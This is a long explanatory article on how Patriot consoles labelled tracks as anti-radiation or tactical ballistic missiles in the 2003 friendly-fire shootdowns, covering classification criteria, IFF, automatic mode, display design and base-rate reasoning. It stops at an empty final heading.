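# The "tactical ballistic missile" and "anti-radiation missile" labels on Patriot consoles in the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

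## The Patriot battery and the shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system that the US Army has operated since the early 1980s. In March and April 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three airmen in them. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's emissions. In the second case the crew launched at what the computer had classified as a tactical ballistic missile. There was no missile in either case. Investigators, Army researchers and reporters have since tried to establish where those labels came from and how far they explain the launches.

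A track is the radar's running record of one object's position, speed, height and heading. Classification is the computer's decision about what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Identification is a separate decision about whether the object is friendly, hostile or unknown. A system can get one of these decisions right and the other wrong.

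### The battery and its crew

A Patriot battery, which Army documents also call a fire unit, consists of a radar, a set of launchers, a control van, and the generators and antenna masts that power and connect them. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter written before the newest Patriot missile entered service, describes these parts. The radar, mounted on a semi-trailer, searches the sky, detects and tracks objects, and guides the battery's missiles toward the target. Up to eight launchers stand apart from the radar and receive commands by fibre-optic cable or radio.

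The launchers hold two kinds of interceptor. The traditional type, the PAC-2, follows commands from the ground until it is near its target, then picks up the target with its own seeker and explodes close by. The PAC-3 destroys its target by hitting it, and is small enough that a launcher can carry 16 of them instead of four PAC-2s.

The engagement control station is a truck-mounted van that houses the weapons control computer. The computer processes track data from the radar, and the launch command goes out from the van. Two soldiers sit side by side at consoles. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes their posts in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The tactical control officer, a lieutenant in the crew he met, sits on the right, and the tactical control assistant sits on the left. The assistant uses a joystick to "hook" a target, or select it on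 the screen, so that the crew can begin to work out whether it is a friend or an enemy.

The second soldier is only a limited check on the first. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that, according to a vice president of Raytheon, the company that builds Patriot, both soldiers have the same display up in the heat of a battle and confirm targets together. They can catch each other's slips this way, but if the display is wrong, both soldiers see the same error, and any correction has to come from elsewhere.

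The battalion's command post, called the information and coordination central, directs several batteries. It has two consoles, one for the tactical director, the officer who directs engagements, and one for an assistant. A panel between them displays the status of every battery in the battalion. According to the U.S. Army manual, the tactical directors at battalion and at the brigade above it discuss identification on one voice circuit, while their assistants use another for engagements. The Air Force has operational control of Patriot units and normally grants the authority to fire, but there were exceptions in 2003. Riggs reports that the battalion he accompanied was on "weapons free", meaning that it could launch without asking anyone higher up, and batteries could also fire in self-defence.

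### Two kinds of missile, and the transponder

A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range missile that burns its fuel early and flies most of its course unpowered, in an arc. Iraq's stock in 2003 included the Al Samoud, the Ababil-100 and the older FROG-7. Crews have very little time to respond to such missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which summarises a history released by the Army command in charge of Patriot in the theatre, puts the time available to detect and engage a FROG-7 at roughly 90 seconds.

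An anti-radiation missile is usually fired from an aircraft and steers toward the source of a radar's signal. The label is unusually alarming to a Patriot crew because it marks a track as a weapon that may be homing on their own radar.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge from the ground that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code. Mode 1 uses unencrypted codes and Mode 4 uses encrypted ones. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may have a transponder that is broken or switched off.

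Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that electronic means of identifying aircraft had shown "low reliability". The center urged crews to use "procedural" methods, such as safe-return corridors along which friendly aircraft fly home. These methods depend on agreed tactics and techniques and do not require a signal to get through.

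### Automatic and semi-automatic

In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor already in flight. These definitions come from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a retrospective by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Army air defence systems.

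Hawley's history of the automatic mode helps explain why it suited Iraq so badly. A systems engineer at the prime contractor told him that its firing logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s designed for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, while Patriot works at lower altitudes, among other air traffic, where it is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify targets. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode at all.

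Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too short a time for a person to take each one, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode when Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came home confident, and by Hawley's account this confidence made automatic operation a habit. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper and lost the argument. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, supports him on the central fact, describing Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 as largely automatic.

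Hawley's main technical complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can steer the firing logic once it is running. The operator is left with what engineers call supervisory control, which means monitoring the machine as it acts and intervening when needed.

### The mission in Iraq

Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's role was defence against tactical ballistic missiles. It had no assigned air defence role, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

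This division of tasks made the computer's classification matter more than it would have in a general air defence mission. It is fairly safe to infer from the Board's wording that a track labelled "aircraft" gave a battery no reason of its own to fire. Only the two missile labels did, and these are the labels involved in the shootdowns.

The Board counts up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four allied nations in the deployment. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 41 American batteries and 13 from coalition partners. Neither document explains the difference between the allied figures.

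Patriot did well against the missiles it was there to stop. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas assigned to Patriot. The Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, while the Army claims nine out of nine. The history that the Arms Control Association summarises lists at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles, 14 of which Patriot did not engage. Four of these were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The Army gave no official reason for the other nine, though the history implies that at least three were on harmless courses. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* similarly quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriots did not fire at six missiles because of where the system predicted they would land.

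Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier report for the same laboratory, instead calculates the rate per engagement. American units fired on 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. That figure alarmed the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, who asked for Hawley's study. It is also more useful for judging a label, because it gives the share of engagements in which the target was not the missile the crew thought it was.

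### The three incidents

In the first incident, on March 23, a Patriot battery in northern Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4 returning from a mission over Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. (A Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), dates the loss to March 22, possibly because of time zones.) In the second, on March 24, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery and survived. In the third, on April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18C Hornet over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

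The F-16 incident differs from the others because no Patriot label led to a launch. The aircraft was on its way to a mission near Baghdad when a Patriot radar locked on to it, tracking it as it would before a shot. The pilot fired an AGM-88 HARM, the standard American anti-radiation missile, and hit the radar. Central Command confirmed this the next day in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Mark Kitchens, said the incident happened on Monday, March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf. Dewitte (2003), in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, adds that the jet was an F-16CJ and that the battery had PAC-3 missiles.

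Every account agrees that nobody was hurt, but they differ on the damage. Kitchens said that the HARM had damaged the radar. The Washington Post, in a passage reproduced in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), reported that it had destroyed the radar dish. An unnamed defence official in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said that the strike had knocked the radar out. The battery evidently lost the use of the radar, at least for a time, but it is less clear whether the Army could repair it.

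The same official attributed the lack of casualties to the distance between the radar and the rest of the battery. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken shelter from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic. It gives no source, and Central Command's statement does not mention this, so the claim is best treated as rumour.

It is also uncertain how close the battery came to firing. The Post wrote that it had "apparently" locked on and prepared to fire, but Central Command confirmed only the lock. None of these accounts gives the category that the Patriot computer had assigned to the F-16. Hawley's tally of 11 engagements, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, includes no shot at the F-16 or at the HARM, even though Patriot had permission to defend itself against that kind of weapon.

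The F-16 pilot also misidentified the battery. The Defense Science Board says that it was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", and the Air Force likewise maintained that the pilot had not known whose radar it was. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, quotes another F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad that they now had one radar fewer. Lambeth describes pilots dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring hard and urgently calling controllers to make a Patriot battery break its lock. Many of them, he writes, thought Patriot more dangerous to them than any missile in Iraq's inventory.

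Kitchens said that everyone involved had acted according to their training. He called the F-16 and Tornado incidents "separate and distinct" and denied that the second pointed to a fault in Patriot or in its ability to tell friend from foe. He spoke one day after the event, when the investigation had barely begun. The Board later treated all three incidents as a group.

### Public and secret reports

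Much of the official record is secret. The Board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and produced a secret final report and a short public summary, which was published in January 2005. The summary gives only the titles of the briefings the members heard, which included an Army Inspector General investigation and an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 incident.

The Army's boards of inquiry also wrote secret reports. Hawley read documents from the inquiries for his 2007 study and notes that several of the phrases he quotes come from them. His work is therefore one of the closest public views of the boards' conclusions, though he selected the phrases to fit an argument about automation that he had been making for over a decade.

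Central Command ran its own investigations and released brief results. It announced its finding on the Tornado in May 2004 and its finding on the F/A-18 in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, attributes the F/A-18 delay to a review ordered by the head of the command. Even in December, Central Command released a summary without explaining why the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

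In November 2003 the Army's Fort Bliss accidentally put a confidential "Initial Lessons Learned" briefing on its website, and the think tank GlobalSecurity copied it before the Army took it down. Riggs drew on that briefing, on unnamed Army sources and on what he had seen in Kuwait. This makes his report the most detailed public account of the consoles before the F/A-18 launch, and also one of the hardest to check. Even the secret files might not settle every point, since the Board, which had access to far more than the public does, wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

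## How the Patriot computer classified a track

The Army keeps the inner workings of Patriot's classification software secret, but two public documents describe it in outline. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) is a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) is an Army plan for trials of an upgrade that included new software for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Neither document gives the speeds, heights or angles that led the computer to give a track a particular label. The test plan leaves secret figures blank, including the share of objects that the computer had to classify correctly.

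### From track to label

The computer began with an object's flight profile, which is the speed, height, heading and any climb or descent in its track. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and "other characteristics", including the lack of an IFF response. The ministry does not list the rest.

The Army's requirements for the upgraded system, which Ash and colleagues reproduce, also called for it to accept intelligence data from outside the battalion and to assume that the data were true. It is unclear how much this affected classification in 2003.

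The computer then compared the track with stored criteria for how each kind of missile flies and behaves. The ministry writes that the Tornado had "met all classification criteria". This suggests a checklist of conditions that a track had to meet, more than a score that weighed the evidence for and against. That is an inference from one phrase, but it fits the fact that the result was a category.

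According to the test plan, the computer had to separate tactical ballistic missiles from all other objects, then sort the ballistic missiles by type. The other objects included aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and, as a special category, anti-radiation missiles. The crew's console showed the result as a symbol.

The computer could change a track's label as the radar collected more measurements. The British board of inquiry believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The ministry's summary does not give the replacement label or mention any attempt to check this by replaying the recorded track. The reasoning is plausible, because a descending aircraft and a missile diving at a radar can look much alike over a short stretch, but the aircraft will eventually level off or turn, while the missile has to keep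 heading for the radar.

An early label rests on less evidence than a late one. According to the British Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", which meant acting on the label when it was least reliable.

### Where identification came in

Formally, identification was a separate task from classification, and Ash and colleagues planned to measure the two separately. *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, from the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also lists them as different tasks, along with discriminating, which means telling a real threat from decoys and debris.

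The test plan applied the friend-or-foe measure only to objects that were not ballistic missiles. This is reasonable if the classification is right, since a ballistic missile heading for friendly troops is very unlikely to be friendly. But if the classification is wrong, operators may not ask whether the object is friendly, which would have exposed the mistake.

Classification and identification also overlapped for anti-radiation missiles. IFF replies are meant for identification, but Patriot also used the absence of a reply when classifying tracks as anti-radiation missiles. Missiles do not carry transponders, so a track that replies can't be one. The Ministry of Defence reports the board's conclusion that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being labelled a missile.

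The lack of an IFF reply is much weaker evidence than a reply. If a friendly aircraft's transponder failed, the crew could not confirm the aircraft as friendly, and the computer was also more likely to classify it as a missile. A crew that then challenged the track by IFF and got no reply might take this as confirmation of the label, although the computer had already used the lack of a reply in assigning it.

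### The breadth of the anti-radiation missile criteria

The British board's main criticism of the software was that its stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many different types available worldwide and were "therefore very broad". The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent towards its base. The board said the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, and it named the generic criteria as a contributory factor in the accident.

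A rule that has to admit all anti-radiation missiles must be broad, because the missiles differ in speed, approach altitude and dive angle. Some aircraft will therefore meet its criteria. A rule written only for the few types that Iraq might have owned could have been narrower.

There was a reasonable case for the wider rule. A Patriot battery may deploy to any theatre, intelligence about an enemy's arsenal may be incomplete, and a missed anti-radiation missile can destroy the radar the battery depends on. Wide criteria miss fewer missiles but misclassify more aircraft as missiles, a tradeoff that gets worse as the number of aircraft increases.

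Let h be the share of real anti-radiation missiles that the criteria catch, and f the share of friendly aircraft that they catch by mistake. If the radar tracks N friendly aircraft for every real missile, the chance that a given missile label is right is h / (h + fN). The true values are secret, so the ones used here are invented. With 10,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, wide criteria that catch 99 percent of missiles and one aircraft in 1,000 would produce about ten false labels for every true one, so a label would be right about 9 percent of the time. With narrower criteria that catch 90 percent of missiles and one aircraft in 10,000, a label would be right about 47 percent of the time, but the battery would miss one missile in ten instead of one in a hundred.

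In Iraq, friendly aircraft far outnumbered hostile anti-radiation missiles. Coalition aircraft were flying constantly, while the Iraqi air force was not flying at all, and anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft. In these conditions, even a fairly accurate classifier will be wrong most of the time when it reports an anti-radiation missile, which is a strong reason to fit the classification criteria to the theatre.

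The board's public summary lists eight groups of contributory factors without ranking them, and it does not show that tighter criteria would have excluded this Tornado. Whether they would have depends on which missiles the coalition believed Iraq had and how closely a descending jet resembled them.

### Tracks with no object behind them

The Patriot computer mislabeled a real aircraft in the Tornado case, but it can also label a track when no object exists. Hawley attributes the ballistic missile track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar.

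Radar engineers know how one radar can cause false detections on another, though the details for Patriot are not public. A radar finds the distance to an object by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. Its receiver also picks up other signals on the same frequencies, including pulses from nearby radars. If one arrives while the receiver is listening, the radar may process it as an echo and calculate a distance to an object that is not there.

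Tracking software looks for a series of detections that could belong to one moving object, so a single stray detection does little harm. Interference from another radar can produce such a series, because that radar also transmits at regular intervals. If the two sets of pulses drift slowly out of step, each false echo arrives slightly earlier or later than the last, and the false target seems to move steadily. Its apparent speed depends on the timing of the two transmitters, so it can be far higher than any aircraft's.

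The classifier then handles the false track like any other. The track has a speed, a heading and perhaps a height, but no IFF reply. If these measurements resemble a missile's flight, the computer labels the track a missile. In a sense, the classifier has correctly applied its criteria to bad measurements. Tightening the criteria would remove some false tracks, but the error arises earlier, in the detections. DOT&E's account of Patriot testing in 2018 still listed mitigating false tracks as one purpose of the newest software release.

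### The Safeguard inheritance and "brittleness"

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic firing logic came from the Safeguard anti-missile system. The engineer he questioned was talking about engagement control, the part of the software that manages a shot, and did not say that the rules for recognising an object also came from Safeguard. The anti-radiation missile software in the 1996 upgrade was certainly much newer. The link to Safeguard is therefore better evidence of how readily a label could lead to a launch than of where the label came from.

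The two parts depend on each other, however. Safeguard's computer could fight mostly alone with little risk to friendly aircraft, because almost none fly at the altitudes where it was meant to work. N was therefore close to zero, and a missile label was likely to be right. Patriot used the same logic, which relied on accurate labels, where N was large.

Hawley calls the result "brittle", meaning that the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984, and he writes that this early work already pointed to the problem in engagements with aircraft. He argues that such software works in black and white and leaves ambiguous cases to the operators, who can resolve them only if they have the time and expertise. This description fits a classifier that outputs a single category, because a track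 that barely meets the criteria gets the same label as one that meets them comfortably. Operators may therefore not know that a case is doubtful when they need to.

### What the tests showed before the war

Hawley reports that "a series of Patriot operational tests" had shown the Army that the automated engagement logic was prone to misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and knowledge of it did not reach operator training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Hawley writes that users either did not hear about the problems or heard and did little about them. His later retrospective also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, which he attributes to faulty classification and identification in automatic mode.

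Hawley does not name the tests or give error rates, and public records of the test programme provide little of this information. The test that Ash and colleagues planned took place in May and June 1996. DOT&E's *Patriot PAC-3 Missile System*, a review of the programme for 1998, describes that test as successful and does not mention misclassification.

The 1996 test plan helps explain how Patriot could do well in testing and still mistake aircraft for missiles. Crews were to face anti-radiation missiles only in a simulator, because firing real ones at a manned radar would have been dangerous and expensive. The Army had used the simulator since the early 1980s without formally validating it, and intended to accredit it before the recorded trials. The main measure for anti-radiation missiles was the share of them that the computer classified correctly. Wide criteria can score well on that measure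 even if they also match aircraft. A second measure, the share of all non-ballistic objects that the computer evaluated correctly, could reflect aircraft mistaken for missiles, but would not separate those mistakes from other errors.

The test also did not directly check for mistaken shots. The Army required Patriot to keep "erroneous engagements" below a set percentage, but the plan postponed checking this until a later test, when newer software would be ready. The requirement listed decoys, spurious targets, artillery shells, friendly missiles, drones and jamming as things Patriot should not shoot at by mistake. The list did not include friendly aircraft, although one planned measure, the share of non-threatening objects engaged, was broad enough to cover them. The test was also unlikely to reveal much about false tracks. It counted incidents of electromagnetic interference, but under voice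 and data communications.

The later test took place before the war. DOT&E lists a combined report on the PAC-3 system's operational and live-fire testing dated October 2002, five months before the invasion, and any result on erroneous engagements is probably there. The office's public remarks do not address them. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to its report for 2003 notes that PAC-3 finished its initial operational testing before deployment but did not demonstrate "ripple fire", the launch of two interceptors in quick succession at one target. FlightGlobal's *Overcoming recent test failures will be crucial to US ballistic missile defence* describes similar trouble in the four flight tests of 2002, in which three of seven PAC-3 missiles failed to launch. It also reports one miss, against a cruise missile, caused by an inaccurate cue from the ground.

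The claim that tests had exposed misclassification rests mainly on Hawley. He was in a good position to know, since he reviewed two decades of Patriot test reports and human-factors assessments for his 2007 study. According to Hawley, a problem could appear in the data but not in the conclusions because evaluators tended to dismiss human performance problems as isolated training issues that units could fix later, and most were never fixed.

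It was assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known weakness in classifying tracks. According to Hawley, their ability to do so was never tested. Many had no reason to try, because the Army let its Patriot units go on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with anti-radiation or ballistic missiles.

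## What the operators saw on the console

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado learned of the supposed missile from a symbol on a screen. According to the Ministry of Defence, the symbol "indicated that an Anti-Radiation Missile was coming directly towards them". This is the plainest official description of a missile label in 2003, but it does not include the symbol's shape or any figures beside it. It is also unclear from the wording whether the symbol showed the direction or the crew inferred it from the track's movement.

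Army manuals describe some of the rest. The most detailed, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), covers the console's switches, tables and warnings, but the Army wrote it 16 years before the shootdowns, when Patriot was a weapon against aircraft. It lists detecting and identifying targets among the radar's functions, but not classifying them. A later Army handbook, *FM 44-100-2*, lists classification and identification as separate functions, so the missile labels may well have come after the 1987 manual. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) is closer in date to the war, but it covers doctrine and leaves technical detail and classified capabilities to separate companion volumes.

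At least part of the 1987 design seems to have survived. The manual calls the console's tables of data "tabs", and the Defense Science Board lists an April 2004 discussion of Patriot battle management that covered "software tabs, etc." Any claim that other features of the 1987 console remained in 2003 is an inference.

### On the screen at once

In 1987, each console had a situation display that showed tracks as symbols, and space for tabs and short alert messages. One of the two operators in the engagement control station was responsible for starting and monitoring engagements, and the other for making sure that the battery did not engage friendly aircraft. By 2003, crews were reportedly confirming targets together.

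A broken hexagon around a track's symbol meant that the track was waiting for engagement, and a solid one meant that the battery had already fired on it. After a launch, an operator who had selected the track also saw the interceptor's symbol moving away from the battery, a line linking it to its target, and the time left until they met.

The Department of Defense (1996) later set common rules for symbols on Army displays in *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*. A hostile or unknown track has a solid outline if a unit can engage it and a dashed outline if it cannot. Other markers identify tracks awaiting engagement, tracks already under fire, and groups of aircraft flying close together. The standard also provides for vectors that show an object's speed and heading. It covers air defence systems but lets designers tailor it to each one. None of these documents shows how closely Patriot's console followed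 it.

These signs show what an object is doing now or what the battery is doing about it. A heading vector, for example, shows a track's current direction but not its earlier path.

The 1987 console also displayed a "self-defense threat" alert if a target threatened the battery itself, provided the crew had entered the battery in the computer as a place to defend. The U.S. Army manual advised crews to give the battery the same priority as the most important place on the list. If this feature was still in use in 2003, a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile heading for the radar would probably have produced both the missile symbol and a warning that the crew was under attack.

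### What an operator could call up

To see more information about a track, an operator had to select, or "hook", it. One tab, "track amplifying data", then showed which place the target threatened, how important that place was, and how long the crew had left to act. At the battalion's command post, the tab also listed the batteries tracking the target.

The time left to act ("time to last launch" in the manual) is the time the target needs to reach the threatened place minus the time an interceptor needs to reach the target. In a hypothetical case, if the target is 50 seconds away and an interceptor needs 15 seconds, the crew has 35 seconds to launch. A negative figure means the target could reach the place before an interceptor could reach it. At the battalion post, an alert appeared the first time this figure fell below 10 seconds for any defended place.

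A separate switch called up the engagement data display. The left side listed the "to-be-engaged queue", the computer's ranking of the most threatening targets the battery was allowed to engage. The right side listed targets the battery had already fired on. The computer re-ranked the queue every second, but the battery's display kept the old order until the operator pressed the switch again. A blinking target number meant that the order on the screen was out of date.

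In automatic mode, one column of this display became a countdown to launch. Units could set a review period of up to 30 seconds that kept a target on the queue so an operator could look at it before the system fired. A dash beside the countdown meant that only the review period was delaying the launch. None of these documents gives the setting that units used in Iraq.

In the manual's unclassified description, the rules for ranking targets did not take account of how sure the computer was about them. A target's identity determined only whether the system could engage it automatically. The system never automatically engaged friends, and it engaged unknown targets only when the weapons status was "free" and hostile ones when it was "free" or "tight". It then queued eligible targets by the importance of the place they threatened and then by the interceptor's flight time, and moved those with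 less than 10 seconds left ahead. A doubtful hostile track heading for the battery could therefore rank above one the computer was sure of that was heading for somewhere less important.

The console did give operators access to radar evidence in one case, jamming. Some enemy aircraft carry repeaters, devices that send back false copies of a radar's pulses. When the computer detected a possible repeater, it could alert an operator to "use A-scope", a display that plotted the strength of the returning signal against distance in two traces. If the traces were the same and the spacing matched, the track was probably an ordinary target, but if the spacing differed, it was probably a repeater. The operator entered 0 for an ordinary target, 1 for a repeater and 2 for "don't know".

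An operator could call up the A-scope for any hooked track, but while it was on, the display no longer showed static information such as defended places and safe corridors for friendly aircraft. According to the manual, operators should also switch off the alerts if there were too many to handle, and the system would perform just as well without their help. Even so, with the A-scope, Patriot's designers had once given operators a way to examine the evidence for a computer's judgement and record uncertainty about it. None of the public documents describes anything similar for a missile label.

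### Confidence and track history

A common claim about the shootdowns is that the console gave crews neither a measure of confidence in the label nor a history of the track. The public record supports the point about confidence better than the one about history, but it proves neither.

None of the documents mentions a confidence figure for a missile label. Both the ministry and the Army's 1996 test plan refer to a symbol. The 1987 manual describes an engagement from the first search to the check on whether the target was destroyed, without mentioning a figure for how sure the computer is of a track. That omission would be strong evidence if the manual described the 2003 console, but it doesn't, so the claim that operators saw no such figure rests mostly on the absence of any mention.

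The 1987 software calculated something close to a confidence score for identity. It added points when a track behaved like a friend, for example by flying in a safe corridor, and subtracted them when it behaved like an enemy, for example by entering a prohibited area. It recalculated the total every few seconds and used it to classify the track as a friend, an assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The software had three sets of point values, for peacetime, increased alert and wartime, so it could classify the same flight differently depending on which set a unit had chosen.

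The U.S. Army manual lists the possible identities but does not mention any way for an operator to see the total. Crews apparently saw only the category, although the total could have shown whether a hostile track was a borderline case. It is unclear whether the missile classifier of 2003 had a comparable number. If it worked as a checklist, it would not have produced a score unless its designers had added one.

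The manual does use the word "confidence" for the battery's own position. When a crew set up the radar, it entered a "location data confidence level" to record whether the position came from a survey, a modified survey or a map. The battalion's software used this level when correcting errors in a battery's bearings. The designers had therefore provided a way to record the reliability of the battery's position, but this setting did not cover a target's type or identity.

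Patriot did keep one kind of record, so the claim about history is too strong in its simplest form. When a battery began following a track that another unit already had, the battalion's computer sent the battery the track's identity and "identification history". In manual identification mode, an alert told the battalion's operators when more of this history had arrived. The manual does not describe how the history looked on the screen or how much of it the crew in the van could read.

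This record was about whether an object was friendly, however, and none of the documents describes a record of changes in its type. Such a record could have mattered in the Tornado case. The jet met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent, so if the battery was already tracking it before then, its label must have changed. An operator who saw that a supposed missile had been an aircraft a short time earlier would have had a good reason to doubt the new label, since missiles do not usually begin as aircraft on a radar screen. (A missile launched from an aircraft might appear to do so if the computer confused the two tracks, so a change of label would not have been conclusive.)

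The documents also don't mention a trail showing a track's past positions. An operator could watch a symbol move and remember where it had been, but this would help little if the label appeared soon after the track did, or if the operator had been looking at something else. The crew in the Tornado case had about a minute at most. If an operator dropped a track, the battery discarded everything it held on the object. The battery would probably detect the object again, but it would get the identification history back only if other batteries had been following the object and the battalion's computer sent it to the battery.

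The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions" of the war. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The public summary does not specify what was wrong with the displays. It supports the general complaint that they served the crews badly, but it does not show that a confidence figure or a track history was missing.

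There is also evidence that crews did not absorb what the console showed. When Hawley's study began, Major General Michael Vane, who had asked for it, was worried by an apparent "lack of cognizance" among operators of what was on their situation displays, and by their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team later agreed. If they were right, adding more information to the screen would not by itself have made crews use it.

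Hawley also explains why the Army's evaluations were unlikely to find the problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Army's human-factors specialists concentrated on things like control layout, display features and symbol design, and relied heavily on questionnaires and expert interviews. These methods can show that operators can read a missile symbol and tell it from an aircraft symbol, but they are much less likely to show whether an operator can tell when the symbol is wrong.

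This mattered more once operators were supervising an automatic system. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the operator approves it, which corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto an action before the computer takes it, which corresponds roughly to automatic mode. An operator needs a reason to veto, but if the console shows a missile symbol, a high priority and a countdown, the information on the screen favours launching. Any reason for doubt has to come from the operator's training or from someone outside the van.

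### What a bare label leaves out

The Board compared nine ballistic missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties and described this as a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". The ratio is actually about 4,556 to 1. Applying the formula used for the anti-radiation missile criteria to these totals would give how often a missile label would be right.

The example that follows is an illustration. The totals are real, but the error rates are again invented. Suppose that a classifier recognises 99 percent of real missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Nine real missiles would produce about 8.9 true labels, and 41,000 sorties would produce 4.1 false ones. A missile label would then be right about 68 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on the rate of false labels:

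| Friendly sorties labelled as missiles | True labels | False labels | Chance that a label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 96% |

The crew would see the same symbol whatever the classifier's error rate. If the classifier mislabeled one sortie in 1,000, the label would be wrong more than four times out of five. If it mislabeled one in 100,000, the label would almost always be right. The label is more likely right than wrong only if the classifier mislabels fewer than about one sortie in 4,600.

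The classifier's success rate with real missiles has very little effect by comparison. If it recognised all nine real missiles instead of 99 percent of them, the chance that a label in the middle row was right would rise by less than half a percentage point. Yet that success rate was the Army's main test measure for anti-radiation missiles, and a crew that knew it might easily take 99 percent to mean that a label was 99 percent certain to be right.

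A confidence figure could have misled crews in a similar way. If the computer derived it only from the radar track, it would show how closely the track matched the criteria for a missile, and an aircraft flying like a missile could match them very well. To estimate the chance that the label was right, the computer would also have needed a rough idea of how many aircraft and missiles were in the area. In 1987, units could already switch the software between point values for peace and war, but none of the documents describes an adjustment for the amount of friendly traffic.

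The example is crude because it treats each sortie as one chance of error, though several batteries might track the same aircraft, each for some time. The Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units were "in the millions". Multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 fire units gives about 2.5 million, and one error per million would then produce two or three false labels. The example also leaves out false tracks, which can appear when no aircraft is present.

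The results of the war do not show how often the labels were wrong either. Hawley's 18 percent is the share of American engagements that were against friendly aircraft, so it leaves out any false missile labels that crews saw without firing or that the computer corrected in time. The public record does not include a count of such cases, so the share of labels that were wrong could have been well above 18 percent.

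### Whether Iraq fired any anti-radiation missiles

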